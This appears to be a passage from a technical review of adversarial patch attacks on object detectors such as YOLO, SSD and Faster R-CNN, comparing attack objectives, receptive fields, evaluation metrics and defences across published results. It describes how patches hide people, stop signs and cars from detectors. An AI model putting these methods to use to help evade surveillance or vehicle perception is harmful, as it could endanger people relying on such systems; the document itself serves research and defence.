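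That survey also describes how Monteuuis and colleagues re-evaluated four such attacks, with results that cast doubt on the attacks' practical effect. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between model sizes. The original tests also used a limit of 30,000 output boxes, whereas the software's default is 300. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit to 10, the attacked detectors returned 6 to 8 boxes, compared with 5 on normal images.

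The limit applies only after NMS has finished, so it doesn't reduce the time NMS takes. It doesn't guarantee correct boxes either. If only five of 300 output boxes are correct, precision is below 2%. If false boxes outscore real ones, the limit cuts off the real ones and recall falls too.

Detectors without NMS can also produce many false boxes. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR with whole-image perturbations. In one street scene, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 raised YOLO26's output from 7 boxes to 40. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the extra boxes slowed the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame. The experiment doesn't show that a printed patch could do the same.

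### TriPatch: one patch aimed at three outputs

TriPatch, published by Yan and colleagues in April 2026, tries to cause several of these failures together. Its objective combines the confidence term and the two overlap penalties described earlier. Both penalties are also multiplied by confidence, c. Leaving out the averaging and weights, they are:

- **Box offset:** IoU × c, for a predicted box and a real person's box.
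- **NMS:** log(1 + eᵘ) × c₁ × c₂, for each pair of high-scoring boxes, where u is again their overlap minus the NMS limit.

A fourth term keeps the patch's colours and smoothness within a printable range.

Yan and colleagues found that removing any one of the three attack terms weakened the patch against YOLOv5 on INRIA Person, and they conclude that all three are essential. A simpler explanation is possible, because confidence is a factor in every term. The optimiser can reduce the box-offset and NMS terms just by lowering scores, without moving any box, so removing either term also removes some of the pressure to lower scores. The ablation measured only mAP, so it can't show whether boxes drifted or NMS deleted good ones. Reporting the result at several IoU thresholds, as Huang and colleagues did, would have helped to separate these effects.

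The table gives each detector's remaining mAP when Yan and colleagues tested it with a patch they had computed for it. It also includes their results for the older attack by Thys and colleagues, which only lowers scores.

| Detector | TriPatch, INRIA Person | Attack by Thys and colleagues, INRIA Person | TriPatch, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89% | 5.66% | 0.59% |
| YOLOv3 | 11.98% | 13.89% | 1.33% |
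| YOLOv3-tiny | 2.15% | 8.74% | 0.40% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.87% | 19.67% | 11.25% |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19% | 13.39% | 3.55% |
| YOLOv8 | 7.42% | 16.24% | 2.78% |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95% | 15.78% | 2.52% |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40% | 39.41% | 8.31% |

As in the YOLOv2 test by Thys and colleagues, each detector is scored against its own output on unpatched images, so it starts at 100% by definition. The 28.40% for Faster R-CNN therefore measures agreement with that output, including any mistakes in it.

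TriPatch beat the older attack on every detector, but by less than one point on YOLOv4 and by 11 points on Faster R-CNN. The two attacks also differ in their colour constraints and simulated distortions, so the extra terms may not explain the whole improvement. Faster R-CNN had the highest remaining mAP on INRIA Person, but on COCO its remaining mAP was lower than YOLOv4's. Yan and colleagues write that the attack generally works better on INRIA Person, yet all eight of these patches left a lower mAP on COCO.

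### The same patch at different thresholds

An attack's measured success rate depends on the detector's confidence threshold, and researchers use different ones. Gu and colleagues mostly used 0.25, *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) used 0.3, Thys and colleagues used 0.4 and Huang and colleagues used 0.5. Yang and colleagues used thresholds as high as 0.99 to keep false faces rare. Suppose a patch cuts every person's score from 0.90 to 0.35. Its success rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5 and zero at 0.25 or 0.3. A lower threshold instead favors an appearing attack, because a false box that scores 0.35 counts at 0.3 but not at 0.5.

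*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) shows this on one picture, using a whole-image perturbation. Late in the optimisation, the detector found nothing at a confidence threshold of 0.50, but at 0.25 it still found objects, with inaccurate boxes.

AdvSerial would probably look weaker at a threshold of 0.25 too. If all 392 of the hidden people had scored below 0.25, the other 133 would have needed an average above 0.8 to produce the reported mean of 39.38%. But Huang and colleagues say the attacked scores fall mostly between 0 and 0.6, so a lower threshold would almost certainly detect some of the 392. It would also produce more false boxes on ordinary images, so operators can't simply lower it to defeat the attack.

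The confidence threshold also changes mAP, because discarding low-scoring boxes cuts off the end of the precision-recall curve. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) tested one patch for YOLOv3 at three thresholds, placing it at random positions in COCO images.

| Threshold | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
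| 0.001 | 55.4% | 13.8% | 41.6 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 10.4% | 39.9 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 7.2% | 33.7 | 82% |

Raising the threshold makes the patch look weaker when measured by mAP points lost, but stronger when measured by the share of mAP lost. Comparing two studies requires knowing both the threshold and the mAP without a patch.

### Average precision can hide a fall in confidence

Yang and colleagues advise against judging patches by AP because it reflects only the order of the scores. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) later measured how far confidence can fall while AP barely changes. They trained versions of YOLOv3 to find cars in aerial video of a side street and tested them on 63 images. For each version, they computed a new patch to go on the car roofs.

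| Training of the YOLOv3 model | Mean confidence, without and with patch | AP, without and with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original street images | 0.89 → 0.11 | 0.98 → 0.27 |
| Weather effects added | 0.96 → 0.14 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Weather effects, random patches and a phase with blacked-out backgrounds | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.30 |

The model trained with weather effects lost most of its confidence but only five points of AP. Its scores for cars were very low, but they must still have been higher than its scores for nearly everything else. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it would have missed most of the cars. Its AP was still 0.95 only because the evaluation kept boxes that a working system would have discarded. The model trained on the original images had almost the same confidence under attack, yet its AP fell to 0.27.

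AP can also make a detector look worse at finding patched objects than it is. The model trained with blacked-out backgrounds kept a mean confidence of 0.59 on patched cars, the highest of the three, but its AP was only 0.30. Wang and colleagues found that it reported many false cars in the background, even without a patch. A further training phase that mixed in the original images raised AP under attack to 0.97 but confidence only to 0.62.

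*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) proposes measuring the fall in score directly. The method sets the threshold close to zero, pairs each original detection with the highest-scoring box that still overlaps it enough, and averages the reduction in objectness. This would have exposed the collapse that AP missed in the model trained with weather effects. On its own, the average doesn't show how many objects disappear. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is a reduction of 37%, but the object is still detected at a threshold of 0.5. Yang and colleagues instead recommend reporting recall at a threshold that keeps precision high, which comes closer to what an operator would experience.

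## YOLO and SSD: dense prediction in one pass

YOLO and SSD compute all their boxes from shared feature maps in a single pass. A patch can change a box's score only by changing the features at that box's location. The damage a patch can do therefore depends on how far its influence spreads across the image.

### How far a patch can reach

A convolutional layer calculates each value from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 × 3 positions. When a patch changes some pixels, every value whose window includes one of them can change. The same happens in the next layer, so the affected area widens with each layer. Pooling layers merge neighbouring values and shrink the map, so each later window covers more of the original image. The detection head then takes the altered features in a cell and outputs altered scores.

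The receptive field of a value is the area of the image that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from each layer's window width k and stride s, the number of positions the window moves at a time. Written from the image upwards, with r₀ = 1, the rule is

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

Each layer widens the receptive field by its window width minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier strides. For example, an invented detector, simpler than any real YOLO, might have a 416 × 416 input and five blocks, each with a 3 × 3 convolution of stride 1 and a 2 × 2 pooling layer of stride 2. Three more 3 × 3 convolutions follow the last block. The five pooling layers reduce the image to a grid of 13 × 13 cells, spaced 32 pixels apart in each direction.

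| Layers | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Block 3 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Block 4 | 8 | 16 + 8 = 24 |
| Block 5 | 16 | 32 + 16 = 48 |
| Three final convolutions | 32 | 3 × 64 = 192 |

Including the starting pixel, the receptive field is 286 pixels wide. A 60 × 60 patch in the middle of the image covers 2% of the pixels and overlaps 9 of the 169 cells. But each cell's receptive field extends 143 pixels from the cell's centre, so the patch overlaps the receptive field of every cell whose centre is within 143 + 30 = 173 pixels of the patch's centre, horizontally and vertically. There are 11 × 11 = 121 such cells.

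This count overstates the patch's power, because pixels near the edge of a receptive field matter much less than those at its centre. A central pixel can affect the output through many chains of overlapping windows, while a pixel at the edge has very few (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). In a stack of n identical layers, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The curve's width grows with √n, whereas the theoretical receptive field grows with n, so the influential region takes up a smaller share of the field as the network gets deeper.

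For windows with equal weights and a stride of one, the curve's standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty 3 × 3 layers have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the curve's standard deviation is only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 15 pixels. Real detectors differ from this simple case. Luo and colleagues found that shrinking the maps widens the effective field, that skip connections (shortcuts around layers) narrow it, and that the field can grow during training.

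The bell curve shows each pixel's influence, measured as the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. This derivative describes the response to small changes. A patch makes large changes, and the attacker chooses the most damaging ones, so a patch may do more harm from a distance than the bell curve suggests.

### Patches that never touch the object

Detectors can benefit from using distant pixels, because an object's surroundings help identify it. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could exploit this in YOLOv2. They pasted a 100 × 100 patch near the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images from PASCAL VOC. For each of the 20 categories, they used only images in which no object of that category overlapped the patch.

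The attack lowered the category's class probability at the cells responsible for the real objects but did not target objectness. When calculating mAP, Saha and colleagues ignored false boxes on the patch, so the score measured damage elsewhere in the image. They optimised some patches for a single image and others, one per category, to work on images not used in the optimisation.

| Patch | Share of image | mAP, one patch per image | mAP, one patch per category |
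|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| 50 × 50 | 1.4% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| 75 × 75 | 3.3% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 100 × 100 | 5.8% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The computed pattern caused the damage, since a white patch, random noise and an unrelated image each left mAP within 0.3 points of normal. Size also mattered a great deal. The 50 × 50 patch for a whole category lowered mAP by less than half a point, even though a patch of about that size reached most of the cells in the invented detector. Placing a patch inside a cell's receptive field evidently isn't enough to change the cell's output much.

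The damage varied widely between categories. With one patch per category, AP fell from 79.3% to 29.7% for aeroplanes and from 75.4% to 65.2% for people, but it hardly changed for dining tables. Some of these figures are based on few images (68 for aeroplanes). On KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, the attack cut AP from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

Saha and colleagues used a confidence threshold of just 0.005, so an object could still count as detected after its score had fallen sharply. The patches would probably hide more objects at the higher thresholds used in practice. However, they tested the patches digitally, always in the same place.

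### Training a detector to ignore its surroundings

Saha and colleagues blamed the detector's reliance on context and tried to reduce it. Their main remedy, Grad-Defense, calculates during training how strongly each location in an intermediate feature map influences a box's score. It scales these influences β so that they sum to 1 over the map, then adds a term to the training objective:

L = −Σ β(i,j), summed over locations (i,j) inside the box

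Minimising this term moves the influence inside the box. The table compares it with other changes to YOLOv2, using one patch per category.

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 56.2% | 20.6 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1% | 64.8% | 11.3 |
| Trained with objects pasted into unrelated photographs | 65.7% | 60.4% | 5.3 |
| Later layers reduced to 1 × 1 windows | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0.0 |
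| Adversarial training, 30 attack steps | 70.5% | 50.5% | 20.0 |

The version with 1 × 1 windows tests the receptive-field explanation most directly. A 1 × 1 layer does not enlarge the receptive field, and the corner patch had no effect on this version. In the invented detector, making the last three layers 1 × 1 would cut the receptive field from 286 to 94 pixels and the number of cells reached from 121 to 25. Using 1 × 1 windows is a poor defence, though, because it lowered YOLOv2's normal accuracy by 17 points.

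Training on objects pasted into unrelated photographs didn't change the model's layers, so its theoretical receptive field stayed the same. The accuracy lost to the patch still fell to about a quarter of what it had been. The model's lower starting accuracy may explain some of that reduction, but the result suggests that the damage also depends on how much the network has learned to use context. Two YOLO detectors with identical layers could then differ in vulnerability because of their training images.

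Grad-Defense kept nearly all of YOLOv2's normal accuracy and recovered almost half the accuracy lost under attack. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, left YOLOv2 with a lower mAP under attack than standard training did. Saha and colleagues did not test patches placed on the object. A detector that relies only on pixels inside the box might do worse against those, because it would have less evidence left when a patch covers part of a person.

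### False boxes can look like a contextual effect

A patch in the corner can also lower AP by creating false boxes on itself, without affecting any real object. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, separated this effect from the patch's effect on real objects. They computed three kinds of 100 × 100 patch for the top-left corner and measured YOLOv2's AP on people, which was 76.1% without a patch. One was DPatch, which is optimised to make the detector treat the patch as the only object in the image. Another used Lee and Kolter's method, and the third used the method of Saha and colleagues.

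| Attack | AP, all boxes counted | AP, ignoring boxes on the patch | Same, with different YOLOv2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 71.4% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Lee and Kolter | 10.6% | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Saha and colleagues | 59.4% | 59.5% | 75.6% |

The patch made with Lee and Kolter's method caused a 66-point drop, but 64 of those points came from false boxes on the patch. It barely affected the detection of real people. Some of the large drop in mAP that Lee and Kolter reported for YOLOv3 may also have come from false boxes, although they used a different detector and random patch positions.

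Only Saha and colleagues' method had a large contextual effect, at 16.7 points. They had reported 10.2 points for people, using a different optimisation schedule and confidence threshold. Labarbarie and colleagues found, in maps of the "person" probability, that the patch pushed it towards zero in almost a quarter of the image. This limited area of damage is consistent with the patch's influence weakening with distance.

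The effect was also fragile. On a YOLOv2 with different weights, the patch lowered the score by only 0.6 points. When Labarbarie and colleagues moved it to the opposite corner, the score was 4.1 points below the 80.0% measured on a matching set of images. They conclude that such patches pose little threat in realistic conditions. But they optimised each patch for one position and one set of weights, so the test can't show how well an attacker would do by optimising over many positions or several detectors.

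Patterns close to an object may be easier to exploit. In Woo and Lee's edited images, strips around a car cut YOLOv3's objectness more than a patch on its roof did. The printed strips were weaker, even though each measured about 3.2 metres by 20 centimetres and three together had nearly twice the area of the roof patch. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (2024) describes a related attack that places the pattern outside the object's box, at a position that depends on where the object is.

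### What the design differences should do

YOLO detectors differ from one another in most of the parts that a patch could exploit. In the table, "preset boxes" are YOLO's anchors or SSD's default boxes, and "top-down fusion" means feeding information from coarse feature maps back into finer ones.

| Detector | Separate objectness score | Preset boxes | NMS | Top-down fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
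| YOLOv2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| YOLOv3, YOLOv7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| YOLOv8 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| YOLOv10 | No | No | No | Yes |
| YOLO26 | No | No | Optional | Yes |
| SSD | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An attacker can hide an object of any class by lowering a single number, its objectness score, so removing objectness should make hiding attacks harder. Evidence from YOLOv2 is mixed. Thys and colleagues put patches on people and hid far more of them by attacking objectness than by attacking the class score. Saha and colleagues used corner patches and found that the class attack lowered mAP slightly more, to 55.4% compared with 58.5% for the objectness attack, even though the class attack ran for at most 250 steps per image and the objectness attack ran for 2,000. Both experiments compare targets within one detector, so the effect of removing objectness from the design is still conjecture.

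Comparing released YOLO versions doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature, because several change at once. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), patches designed to change the label of traffic lights were slightly more effective on YOLOv7 than on YOLOv8. The paper attributes the difference to YOLOv8's better data augmentation and stronger regularisation, but YOLOv8 also dropped objectness and anchors.

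YOLOv3 uses three anchors per cell, so an attacker has to suppress three times as many boxes as in an anchor-free detector with the same grids. But the boxes in a cell share features, so their scores will probably fall together. Anchors should therefore make little difference to a hiding attack, though this too is conjecture.

Newer YOLO versions also differ in how far a predicted box can extend. Jocher and colleagues explain that the box-prediction module used since YOLOv8 typically limits each side to 15 grid steps from the cell, or 120 pixels on a grid with 8-pixel steps. YOLO26 removes both the module and the limit. In principle, a patch could stretch a box farther in YOLO26, but no experiment described here tests this.

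Removing NMS prevents attacks that make it delete a correct box, but it could also make objects easier to hide. At inference, YOLOv10 uses only the head that gives each object a single high-scoring box. If a patch suppresses that box, there may be no high-scoring duplicate to replace it. But the scores of duplicate boxes tend to fall together, so duplicates may offer little protection anyway. Bayer and colleagues attacked both YOLOv10 heads at once, so their results don't show whether relying on a single box makes objects easier to hide.

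YOLO26 would allow a cleaner test because its two heads share a backbone and users can choose between them. Across model sizes, Jocher and colleagues report 40.9–57.5% mAP on COCO with NMS and 40.1–56.9% without it. Their paper treats the NMS-free head as the default, but version 8.4.142 of the software defaults to the denser head with NMS, according to Ultralytics' *New Release*. Researchers who attack YOLO26 therefore need to state which head they used.

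Top-down fusion should help a distant patch affect small objects, because it passes information from coarse maps, which have wider receptive fields, to fine maps. It might also help the detector find a partly covered object by supplying evidence from the surroundings. The 1 × 1 experiment supports the link between receptive field size and the effect of distant patches, but it didn't isolate the effect of fusion.

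Some recent YOLO versions use attention to extend a patch's reach further. The review *YOLO26* (2026) lists partial self-attention in YOLOv10, and *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes a spatial attention block in YOLO26. Self-attention lets distant positions exchange information directly, so the receptive-field formula no longer limits how far a patch can reach. The studies described here do not test whether this makes contextual patches stronger.

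The label "YOLO" will become even less precise with YOLO27, which Ultralytics has announced but not released. According to Sapkota and Karkee (2026), in *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation*, the two smallest YOLO27 models will remain convolutional detectors, while the medium and large ones will use object queries, as DETR does. Patch results from a small YOLO27 may therefore apply poorly to a large one.

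SSD has no top-down fusion, so a patch can change a score predicted from its finest feature map only if it overlaps that prediction's receptive field. In the 300 × 300 version, that map follows ten 3 × 3 convolutions and three pooling layers of VGG-16, and another 3 × 3 convolution makes the predictions. The formula gives a receptive field of 108 pixels. The finest map holds about two thirds of SSD's default boxes, including those for the smallest objects, so SSD should detect small objects more reliably than later YOLO versions when a patch is far away. This comparison with YOLO is conjecture. Saha and colleagues name SSD among the detectors that use context, but they attacked only YOLOv2.

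SSD's low input resolution could make it more or less robust to patches. A patch 60 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image shrinks to 43 pixels in a 300-pixel one, which blurs its fine detail and should weaken it. The object loses detail too, so its score may start closer to the detection threshold, where a weaker patch could suppress it. SSD's duplicate boxes could also make it more robust, since another box could replace one that a patch suppresses. The effects of resolution and duplicate boxes are conjecture, and attacking a complete SSD doesn't separate them from the effects of the rest of its design.

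## Faster R-CNN: region proposals and a second look

Faster R-CNN's first stage is a one-pass detector much like SSD, and its second stage checks the best candidates again. The detector reports an object only if both stages accept it. A patch that creates a false object has to fool both stages, but a patch that hides a real object has to fool only one. The common argument that two stages provide two defences therefore applies only to false objects.

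### Where the detector can lose a real object

The region proposal network passes its best 300 proposals to the second stage, which crops each one from the feature map, classifies it and adjusts its box. A hiding attack can therefore succeed in three ways:

1. None of the 300 proposals covers the object, so the second stage never evaluates it.
2. A good proposal gets through, but the second stage labels it as background or as another class.
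3. The class is right, but the final box misses the object.

Blocking every proposal for an object is hard because the original design ranks proposals by objectness score and has no minimum score. If a patch halved every score in the image, the same 300 proposals would still reach the second stage. The attacker has to push the object's proposals below hundreds of background ones, or create enough high-scoring false proposals to displace them.

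Scrambling the ranking of proposals isn't enough either. When Ren and colleagues ignored the objectness scores and passed 300 random proposals to the second stage, mAP on PASCAL VOC fell only from 56.8% to 51.4%. With 1,000 random proposals, it was 55.8%. The second stage can also repair poor boxes, since mAP was still 52.1% when it received unadjusted anchors.

Several proposals usually cover the same object, because NMS in the first stage removes a proposal only if its IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.7. Suppose a person's box is 100 pixels wide, and the proposal network produces one proposal that matches it, one shifted 18 pixels left and one shifted 18 pixels right. Each shifted box has an IoU of 82 / 118, or 0.69, with the central one, so NMS keeps all three and the second stage has three chances to detect the person.

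### Suppressing hundreds of proposals

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, attacked only the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Their patch minimises a sum over all anchors:

Σ max(s + 1, 0)²

Here s is an anchor's raw objectness score, which is positive when the network rates an object as more likely than not. An anchor with a score of 2 adds 9 to the sum, one with a score of 0 adds 1, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The optimisation therefore acts mostly on the highest-scoring anchors and not at all on those the network already clearly rejects.

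Wu and colleagues computed the patches on COCO photographs and pasted them over people's bodies. They tested two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Version | AP on people, no patch | Plain grey patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature map | 78.7% | 45.9% | 24.5% |
| Feature pyramid (several scales) | 82.2% | 50.0% | 23.5% |

An attack on the proposal network alone removed about 70% of the AP, but a grey rectangle also caused more than half of that loss. Covering the body takes evidence away from the second stage too, so some of the missed people may have had proposals. A patch computed for YOLOv2 did slightly more damage, leaving about 21% on both versions, so an attacker could do more damage than these white-box attacks did.

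Printed posters were less effective. The feature-pyramid version of Faster R-CNN was the most robust of the detectors Wu and colleagues tested on photographs of the posters, even though they had optimised several of the patches partly on it. FCOS, a one-stage detector with the same kind of backbone, was the most vulnerable to posters but held up well against printed shirts. The advantage of two stages evidently depends on how the attacker displays the pattern.

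*Segment and Complete* (2021) instead attacks both stages by raising Faster R-CNN's whole training loss, with a separate patch for each image and position.

Attacking the second stage is awkward because each change to the patch can alter which proposals reach it, so new proposals may replace the ones the attacker has just suppressed. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by attacking a much denser set of proposals. Its camouflage covers eight regions of a person's clothing and accessories, far more of the body than a typical patch. The paper compares an attack on the second stage's class scores with a joint attack on both stages, including their box adjustments.

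| Backbone and pose | Still detected, class scores attacked | Still detected, both stages attacked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standing | 18% | 7% |
| VGG-16, walking | 6% | 4% |
| VGG-16, sitting | 54% | 46% |
| ResNet-101, standing | 30% | 11% |
| ResNet-101, walking | 16% | 6% |
| ResNet-101, sitting | 65% | 56% |

These are the shares of computer-rendered images in which the detector still labelled the person correctly. Without camouflage, the share was at least 95%. The joint attack was stronger every time, but attacking the class scores caused most of the drop. That attack may also have weakened the proposals, since it altered features that both stages use.

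### Two stages share one feature map

Cropping gives the second stage some protection from distant patches, because it receives only the features inside a proposal. But those features also depend on pixels outside the proposal. Ren and colleagues report a receptive field of 228 pixels for the proposal network with a VGG-16 backbone. The network's 3 × 3 sliding window adds 32 of these pixels, since neighbouring cells in the feature map are 16 pixels apart, so each value in the shared map depends on a region 196 pixels wide. A value at the edge of a crop can therefore respond to a patch up to 98 pixels outside it, in an image whose shorter side is 600 pixels. The response would usually be weak at that distance, for the reasons given earlier for one-pass detectors.

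Because the two stages share a feature map, they are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each stage would wrongly accept a certain false object in 30% of images. If their errors were independent, both would accept it in 9% of images, but if they always erred together, both would accept it in 30%.

Separate backbones would make the second check more independent and lower accuracy only slightly. Ren and colleagues trained such a version with VGG-16, and it reached 68.5% mAP, compared with 69.9% for the shared one. It would take longer to run, because the backbone accounts for most of the computing time. Attacking both versions would show how much the shared feature map weakens the second check, but none of the studies described here did this.

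### Background patches against the proposal network

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) attacked one-stage and two-stage detectors in the same way, by targeting what they call the "single shot module". This module is the region proposal network in Faster R-CNN and the entire detector in SSD or YOLO, so the attack objective for Faster R-CNN leaves out the second stage.

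All the patches lie in the background. The method groups nearby objects and places three patches around each group, where changing the pixels has the most effect. Each patch starts at about a fifth of the object's size, stays some distance from it, and can grow over up to 250 steps. The three parts of the objective lower the scores of real objects, push their boxes out of place, and raise the scores of false objects on the patches.

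These patches are much fainter than printed ones. For Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues limited the typical change to about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255, so the attack combines the small area of a patch with the subtlety of a whole-image perturbation. They computed separate patches for each of 2,000 COCO images and tested five backbones.

| Faster R-CNN backbone | AP50, no attack | Real objects' scores lowered | False objects' scores raised | All three parts |
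|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 62.4% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 41.9% |
| MobileNet | 46.1% | 31.6% | 36.0% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 66.0% | 39.9% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 70.0% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 36.8% |

Random noise of the same strength changed AP50 by less than one point. The two deepest backbones lost the most, possibly because their receptive fields are wider, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of receptive field size.

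Li and colleagues also attacked eight one-stage detectors, including versions of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. Averaging the share of AP50 each detector lost tests the two-defences argument directly.

| Part of the attack | Five Faster R-CNN models | Eight one-stage detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Lower real objects' scores | 32% | 24% |
| Shift real objects' boxes | 29% | 30% |
| Raise false objects' scores | 20% | 38% |
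| All three parts | 41% | 44% |

The pattern fits a detector in which each candidate object has to pass two checks. False objects reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy about half as much as they reduced that of the one-stage detectors, presumably because its second stage rejected many of them. Its accuracy fell more when the attack lowered real objects' scores, since the second stage can't recover an object that the first stage didn't propose.

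The comparison is imperfect because the backbones differ and Li and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes on the one-stage detectors, about 8 levels instead of 4.5. The larger changes could explain part of Faster R-CNN's advantage against false objects, but not why it did worse against hiding, since the attack on it was weaker.

Li and colleagues argue that the second stage also undoes some of the box shifts. The averages of 29% and 30% offer little support for this, but the results for individual models do fit it. Shifting boxes was less effective than lowering scores on four of the five Faster R-CNN models, and more effective on seven of the eight one-stage detectors.

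Small objects were far easier to disrupt. Li and colleagues sorted objects into four groups by size. With VGG-16, AP50 for the smallest group fell from 19.5% to 4.4%, while for the largest it fell only from 64.1% to 60.7%. With ResNet-152, AP50 fell from 72.0% to 43.2% even for the largest objects. Li and colleagues suggest that small objects are more vulnerable because a receptive field of fixed size takes in more of their surroundings. Damage declined as they moved the patches farther from the objects.

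The patches hardly transferred between backbones. Across the four Faster R-CNN models in the transfer test, patches computed on another backbone lowered AP50 by at most 6.5 points, while each model's own patches lowered it by at least 20. These models differ only in their backbones, so a shared detection head design was evidently not enough for the attack to transfer. However, faint patches fitted to single images are hard to transfer, so a conspicuous universal patch might transfer better.

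The same group had already shown that Faster R-CNN can fail almost completely when its first stage fails. In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) used a whole-image perturbation aimed only at the proposals. With VGG-16, it cut AP50 from 59.2% to 5.1%. The perturbation also changed the features that the second stage uses, so damage to the proposals may not account for the whole loss.

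### ShapeShifter: stop signs in print

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked the second stage and tested the result on printed stop signs. Their objective averages the classification loss over the m proposals that remain after NMS:

E[ (1/m) Σ L(rᵢ, target class) ] + c · ‖sign − original sign‖²

The loss L is low when the second stage assigns proposal rᵢ to the attacker's chosen class, such as "person". The last term keeps the sign recognisable, and a smaller c permits a stronger pattern. NMS provides no usable gradient, so at each step Chen and colleagues ran the proposal network and held its proposals fixed while they updated the pattern. They changed only the red part of the sign, not the white lettering. The pattern covers most of the sign, unlike a patch stuck to part of it.

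They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. The strongest "person" sign made "person" the top-scoring class in 87% of the photographs. A sign designed to be detected as a sports ball succeeded in only 40%, but in 93% the top class was something other than "stop sign". Less conspicuous versions of the two signs produced the intended class in 13% and 27% of photographs.

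Chen and colleagues then drove slowly towards the signs in a car park, with an ordinary stop sign beside each one as a control. The detector found the control in every frame.

| Printed sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Target "sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| No target class | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

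The attack was designed to change the label, but it hid the sign in more than half of the frames in every drive. The counts don't show whether the proposals disappeared or the second stage's scores all fell below the 30% threshold.

Transfer again depended heavily on the backbone, even among Faster R-CNN models. Chen and colleagues counted how many of the 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign still produced a stop-sign detection. The count was 3 for the Faster R-CNN they had attacked and ranged from 1 to 15 for four others.

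### DPatch and its impossible colours

DPatch, introduced by Liu, Yang and colleagues in *DPATCH* (2018), is the best-known early patch attack on Faster R-CNN. They first pasted the "toaster" patch, made for image classifiers, into a photograph. Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects, because it labels each region separately and a toaster in one need not affect the others.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained their patch using false labels that marked it as the only object in the image. The optimiser adjusted the patch's pixels to bring the detector's predicted boxes and classes closer to those labels. To match them fully, the detector has to rank proposals on the patch highly and reject those on real objects. Maps of the proposals showed that they clustered around the patch, but were spread more evenly without it.

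The default patch was 40 × 40 pixels and sat in the top-left corner. When the patch was 20 × 20 pixels and its target class was "tv", Faster R-CNN reported only a "tv" in the example photographs, with at least 99.7% confidence.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN mAP | YOLO mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 65.7% |
| No target class | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| With a target class | About 1% ("tv") | 1.9% |

The paper reports an mAP of 0.00% for YOLO without a target class, but the scores for the 20 classes average 3.4%. On Faster R-CNN, the result depended heavily on the target class. A "cow" patch left an mAP of 0.4%, while "bike" and "boat" patches left about 25% and 34%.

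These figures come from a patch that no one could print. Lee and Kolter point out that DPatch never restricted its pixels to valid colours, so a pixel could be brighter than white or darker than black. In their tests on YOLOv3, DPatch cut mAP from 55.4% to 9.2% without the restriction but only to 39.6% with it. They also moved, rotated and resized the patch in the restricted test, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

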